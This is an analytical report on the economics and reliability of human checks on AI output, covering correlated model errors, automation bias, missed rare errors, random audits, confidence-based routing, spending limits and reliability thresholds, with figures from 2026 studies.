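*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows a separate limit on the worst outcomes in its method for deciding how much oversight an agent needs. A company can cap the probability of a severe event, or the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, and reject any arrangement that exceeds the cap, even if its average cost is low. Such a cap matters most when nobody can reverse the harm. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) notes that an accuracy score counts an agent returning a result in the wrong format the same as an agent deleting a live database.

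### Copies that fail together

Copies of one model can all make the same mistake on the same input, whereas human clerks make different mistakes on different days. If 1,000 companies use a model that misreads a particular tax form, they all misread it, and an update can introduce the fault at all of them overnight.

Shared errors don't change the average number of errors, so they affect the break-even rule only when losses don't simply add up, which is often the case. A bank can absorb one wrong trade, but thousands of identical trades can move the market against everyone who made them. People also protect themselves from one decision-maker's mistakes by trying another, and *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out that this helps much less when every decision-maker's errors are correlated.

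Hiring shows how large the effect could be. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of them were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible firm would reject, so error doesn't explain the whole gap. But if one firm's model wrongly rates an applicant badly, the next firm's model may do the same.

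Changing supplier may not help much either. The better evidence for doubting that a second supplier's model is an independent safeguard comes from questions with known answers, covered in the section on voting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when forecasting the answers to 568 yes/no questions, but these figures overstate the problem because the paper measures error as the forecast minus the outcome. By this measure, two careful forecasters who both give 50% to a coin toss would have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither made a mistake.

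### The error rate for the task at hand

Applying the rule requires the error rate for the specific task, and an average over many tasks can be badly wrong. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four models on six kinds of financial paperwork. Every model extracted fixed fields from fund documents without an error. One model was right on 93% of all items but on only 32% of those that required reconciling account balances. With the $2 check, the break-even loss is about $39 using the overall figure and about $4 using the reconciliation figure.

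A wrong belief about the error rate can cause harm even when someone checks the work. Lijo had an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, check short financial briefs in which 30% of drafts contained a planted error. The reviewer could look up each of nine figures, and its instructions said that each lookup took three minutes and each missed error would waste ten hours. When told the true error rate, it let no errors through. When told the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. Warning it to treat the 3% claim as unverified hardly helped. The experiment used one model that followed the time estimates in its instructions, so it isn't evidence about people, but companies do use models as reviewers.

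Establishing the rate is expensive. By the rule of three, showing that errors are rarer than e takes about 3/e audits without an error. A company that wants to stop checking has to show that e is below c/(h·L), which takes about 3·h·L/c audits. At c dollars each, the total cost is

3·h·L

With h = 70%, the audit costs about twice the loss from a single error, whatever each check costs. This is a minimum, because an audit needs checks that miss fewer than 30% of errors. The cost is small for a company with a million similar tasks a year, but it could exceed any saving from skipping checks for a company with a few hundred.

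### How well people check

People make many errors when they work without AI. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, auditors found six omissions in 50 AI-drafted notes. Of 36 notes that six doctors wrote by hand for the same cases, 21 left out the same item. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* reports 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians' summaries. Neither comparison is large enough to rank doctors and models, but a system's error rate is hard to interpret until someone has measured the human rate in the same way.

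Human review works well when errors are common and reviewers expect them. *For the record*, a review article on medical note-taking software, reports that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions are harder to catch than false statements, because the reader has to notice what is missing. One draft in the emergency notes described a splint that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the least experienced one left it in.

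Plausible work that has passed some tests is harder to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people each oversee a coding agent on six short tasks. Participants knew that the automatic tests covered only basic functions. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault that these tests didn't reveal. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 faults (39%). On 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence in the result four or five out of five.

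These faults were too common for rarity to explain the misses. Recent experience may have mattered more. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden fault. The researchers adjusted for differences in task difficulty, but 11 cases are few. If the effect is real, alertness after a failure wears off very quickly.

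Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong ones if correcting took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that shallow review can be rational for the reviewer, because careful checking takes effort now while the harm from a missed fault seems remote.

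Giving reviewers an AI assistant doesn't necessarily solve this. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written code reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems, but didn't increase the number of serious problems they found or save them time.

### When errors become rare

Human checking may become less reliable as models improve, because people tend to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of items that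 appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a study in which specialists missed 30% of cancers when cancer was as rare as in ordinary screening, but only 12% of the same cancers when researchers showed them in a set where cancer was much more common.

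People may miss rare targets more often because they stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, but Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to drifting attention. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found no increase in misses for rarer targets, possibly because its task was fairly easy.

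None of these image experiments tested people on AI-written text, and reading a contract differs from searching an X-ray. But if reviewers of AI output also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer, h falls along with e. Suppose people catch 70% of errors at a 1% error rate but only 27% at 0.1%. The break-even loss at 0.1% is then about $7,400, instead of the $2,857 calculated earlier. The errors left after review fall from 0.3% of outputs to 0.073%, so a tenfold drop in the model's error rate reduces errors in the finished work only about fourfold.

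### Whether to keep a weak check

These figures support an argument for dropping the check. It costs $2,000 to have a reviewer read 1,000 outputs, and the reviewer will probably miss the one error among them and may give everyone else false confidence. The company might do more good by spending the money on better tests or faster repairs.

The argument against removing the human check is that it also produces the record of errors. Suppose a company stops checking when the error rate is 0.1%, and an update later raises the rate to 1%. Nobody would know until customers complained, and some errors would never lead to a complaint.

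Random audits can preserve most of that record with far fewer checks. With 100,000 tasks a day, careful audits of 1% of them would find about one error a day before the update and ten a day after it, so the company would notice almost at once. With 1,000 tasks a day, auditing 1% would cover only ten tasks a day. The first error after the update would take about ten days to appear, and by then the system would have made about 100 errors. A small operation therefore has to audit a larger share of its work.

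Planted errors can help keep reviewers alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) mixed 50 images with known targets into a search of 250 images where targets were rare. After each planted image, they told participants whether they had found the target. Participants then found more of the real targets. Several other remedies had failed in earlier research, including delaying the response and showing people which parts of the image they had not looked at.

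Airports already do something similar by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. A company could plant 200 known errors among its AI's outputs and count how many its reviewers catch, which would also let it measure h. However, Becker and colleagues found that planting targets mainly helped people detect similar ones. This is a serious limit, because reviewers who get used to finding planted arithmetic slips may be no better at noticing an invented court case.

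### Checking only the doubtful cases

Routing, the alarm arrangement from the first section, sends a person only the outputs most likely to be wrong.

Suppose a company has 10,000 tasks and two models that each get 2% of them wrong. Each uncaught error costs $500. Checking an output costs $2 and catches 70% of errors. Each model flags a tenth of its outputs as doubtful. The first model's flags cover 90% of its errors. The second model flags outputs at random, so its flags cover 10%. The table gives the combined cost of checks and uncaught errors.

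| Outputs checked | Model that knows when it is wrong | Model that flags at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Flagged tenth | $39,000 | $95,000 |
| All | $50,000 | $50,000 |

With the first model, people check 1,000 outputs and catch 126 of the 200 errors, leaving 74. Checking the other 9,000 would cost more than it saved, because only 0.22% of them are wrong and their break-even loss is about $1,290. With the second model, every group of outputs has the same 2% error rate and a break-even loss of $143, so the company has to check all 10,000, which takes ten times as much human work even though the two models are equally accurate.

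Chatrath and colleagues found a milder version of this difference among real systems. They tested 16 systems on 750 questions about hospital records and sent low-confidence answers to a hypothetical reviewer. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, at 72.5% and 72.8%. To meet a target of 76% reliability, Sonnet 5 needed people to review 29.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 needed 39.2%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values across all cases, and no useful threshold short of reviewing every case met the target.

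If A is the share of outputs that the system accepts without review, its overall reliability is

A·(accuracy of accepted outputs) + (1 − A)·(accuracy after review)

The researchers assumed that reviewers resolve 90% of cases correctly. Overall reliability could then not exceed 90%, however many cases went to reviewers, because the accepted outputs were less accurate than that at every threshold they observed. The 76% target is also far below what most unsupervised work would need.

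In Ahuja's test, when the models stated no confidence, reviewers had to check all the output to be sure of keeping errors below 1%. When the models cited sources and stated their confidence, reviewers could skip about half the output, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the models check their own work first reduced human review only slightly further, to 44%, and took almost twice as long. On summaries of real filings, however, stated confidence was nearly useless.

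Routing can remain useful as error targets get stricter. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) calculates that combining AI judgments with selective human checks costs 35% less than using people alone at a 5% error target, and 39% less at 0.01%. The absolute cost still nearly triples between those two targets.

Sending only low-confidence outputs to human reviewers misses the errors that a model makes confidently, so people need to check some of the other outputs too. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing the flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions within their error target. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases brought 25 within it. Even if the AI flagged every error it could detect, other kinds of error would remain unflagged.

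A model can also abstain and leave the whole task to a person, which usually costs more than a check. If doing the task by hand costs $20 and an error costs $500, abstaining pays when the chance of error is above 4%, ignoring the person's own mistakes. A $2 check of a finished draft pays when the chance of error is above 0.57%. Abstaining therefore makes most sense when a draft would be of little use, for instance because the necessary record is missing.

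### Spending limits and undo

The methods so far lower the number of errors that get through. A company can instead lower L, the loss from each error, which works even if the error rate has reached a floor. If an agent can refund at most $200 per customer, a refund error costs less than the $286 break-even loss, so checking each refund costs more than it saves at a 1% error rate.

The total also needs a limit, because copies of an agent can all make the same mistake. If one misunderstanding leads them to issue 1,000 wrong refunds in an afternoon, a limit of $200 per refund still allows a loss of up to $200,000. A daily limit of $5,000 across all copies would stop them after 25 refunds of $200.

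Being able to undo errors can lower the loss even more. Suppose an uncorrected error costs $5,000, but customers or automatic alarms catch 95% of errors in time to reverse them for $5 each. The average loss per error falls to about $255, again below the break-even loss at a 1% error rate. Almost all of that loss comes from the 5% of errors not caught in time, so the benefit of undo depends on how reliably errors are detected. Princeton University considers rollback especially important for unattended agents, because no person catches their errors before they take effect.

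### Four kinds of task

**Mechanically checkable tasks** include arithmetic, format conversion, formal proofs and code with a complete specification. A program can check every output at almost no cost, and its checks don't become less reliable when errors are rare, as a person's can. If the program leaves 0.1% of accepted outputs wrong, a $2 human check that catches 70% of them is worth paying for only if an error costs more than $2,857. People are more useful for deciding what the program should test. For example, checking amounts against a bank statement's running balance can reveal a misread amount, but Lonkar warns that sums can match by coincidence even when the model has read the wrong figures.

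**Short, reversible tasks** include sorting email, tagging documents and suggesting meeting times. Each error might cost a few dollars, far below the break-even loss of $143 at a 2% error rate. Many of these tasks can go unchecked now, even if error rates never fall below 0.2%. A company still needs audits because a task may be less reversible than it looks. For example, moving an email to the wrong folder is harmless unless the email contains a court deadline.

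In **long, open-ended tasks**, errors are common and checks are expensive. Suppose a review of a week's analysis costs $100 and catches half the serious errors, and each error costs $5,000. Skipping the review would save money only if the error rate were below 4%. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI failed to finish 65% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. That leaves little reason to think the rate of serious errors is below 4%, although failing to finish a task isn't the same as making a serious error.

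Companies seem to have reached a similar conclusion. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Reviewing an agent's plan before the agent carries it out, or checking its work at a few key decisions, can take less work than searching a finished report for mistakes.

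**Rare but catastrophic failures** can occur in tasks such as controlling a power grid or approving an unusual drug combination. If an error costs $100 million, a $2 check that catches 70% of errors is worth paying for unless the error rate is below about three in 100 million. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take about 100 million trials without an error. Under the rule, these tasks therefore keep the human check, but the search experiments suggest that a person watching for such a rare error would probably miss it.

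It makes more sense to prevent the system from taking the dangerous action at all. Utah's prescription pilot did this in part by excluding pain medicines and injectable drugs. Separate software can also enforce hard limits on a machine's speed or temperature. If the action is essential, two people could independently work out the answer before they see the model's, then compare it with theirs.

### Fixed thresholds or comparison with people

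Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say high-stakes autonomous work requires 99.9% to 99.999% reliability. They want companies to set minimum reliability levels before automating a task, much as aviation certifies equipment before it enters service. They accept much lower reliability from an assistant whose work a person approves. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful in that role but unacceptable on its own. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, from the same project, recommends minimum scores for consistency and safety as well as accuracy.

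The break-even rule can be used to convert such thresholds into the cost of an error. If a check costs $2 and catches 70% of errors, three nines is the right threshold when an error costs about $2,900, and five nines when it costs about $286,000. A single threshold for all automation would be too strict for most office work and too lenient for any task where an error could kill someone.

Others start from the errors people already make. If clerks get 2% of forms wrong and an unchecked model gets 0.5% wrong, a rule that demands 99.9% accuracy keeps the clerks and causes 1,500 extra errors in every 100,000 forms. Lijo's measure supports this kind of comparison. An auditor who doesn't know which work involved AI counts the errors in both, and the difference is set against the time saved:

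break-even cost of an error = time saved per task/extra errors per task

The measure gave an unfavourable result for GPT-4 in an experiment with management consultants, on a task chosen to be hard for the model. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes. Those given GPT-4 and some training were right 60% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. They saved 11.5 minutes but made 0.245 extra errors per task, so using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix. GPT-4 is old, but the method would work equally well for a new model.

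Comparing the model with people is the better test for ordinary work, where losses are moderate and add up. It also shows why a threshold that no human worker has ever had to meet is a weak test. But the right comparison is often with a person who uses the model, since that is how the company would otherwise get the work done. Such a person may do better or worse than the model or the person would alone.

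Thresholds have the stronger case when losses are catastrophic or the same error is repeated across many cases. If a thousand doctors each misjudge one drug combination in a thousand, they will mostly misjudge different ones, and a pharmacist or a second doctor can often catch the mistake. A model with half their error rate could give the same wrong answer to every patient taking a particular combination, in every clinic that uses the model, until somebody notices the pattern.
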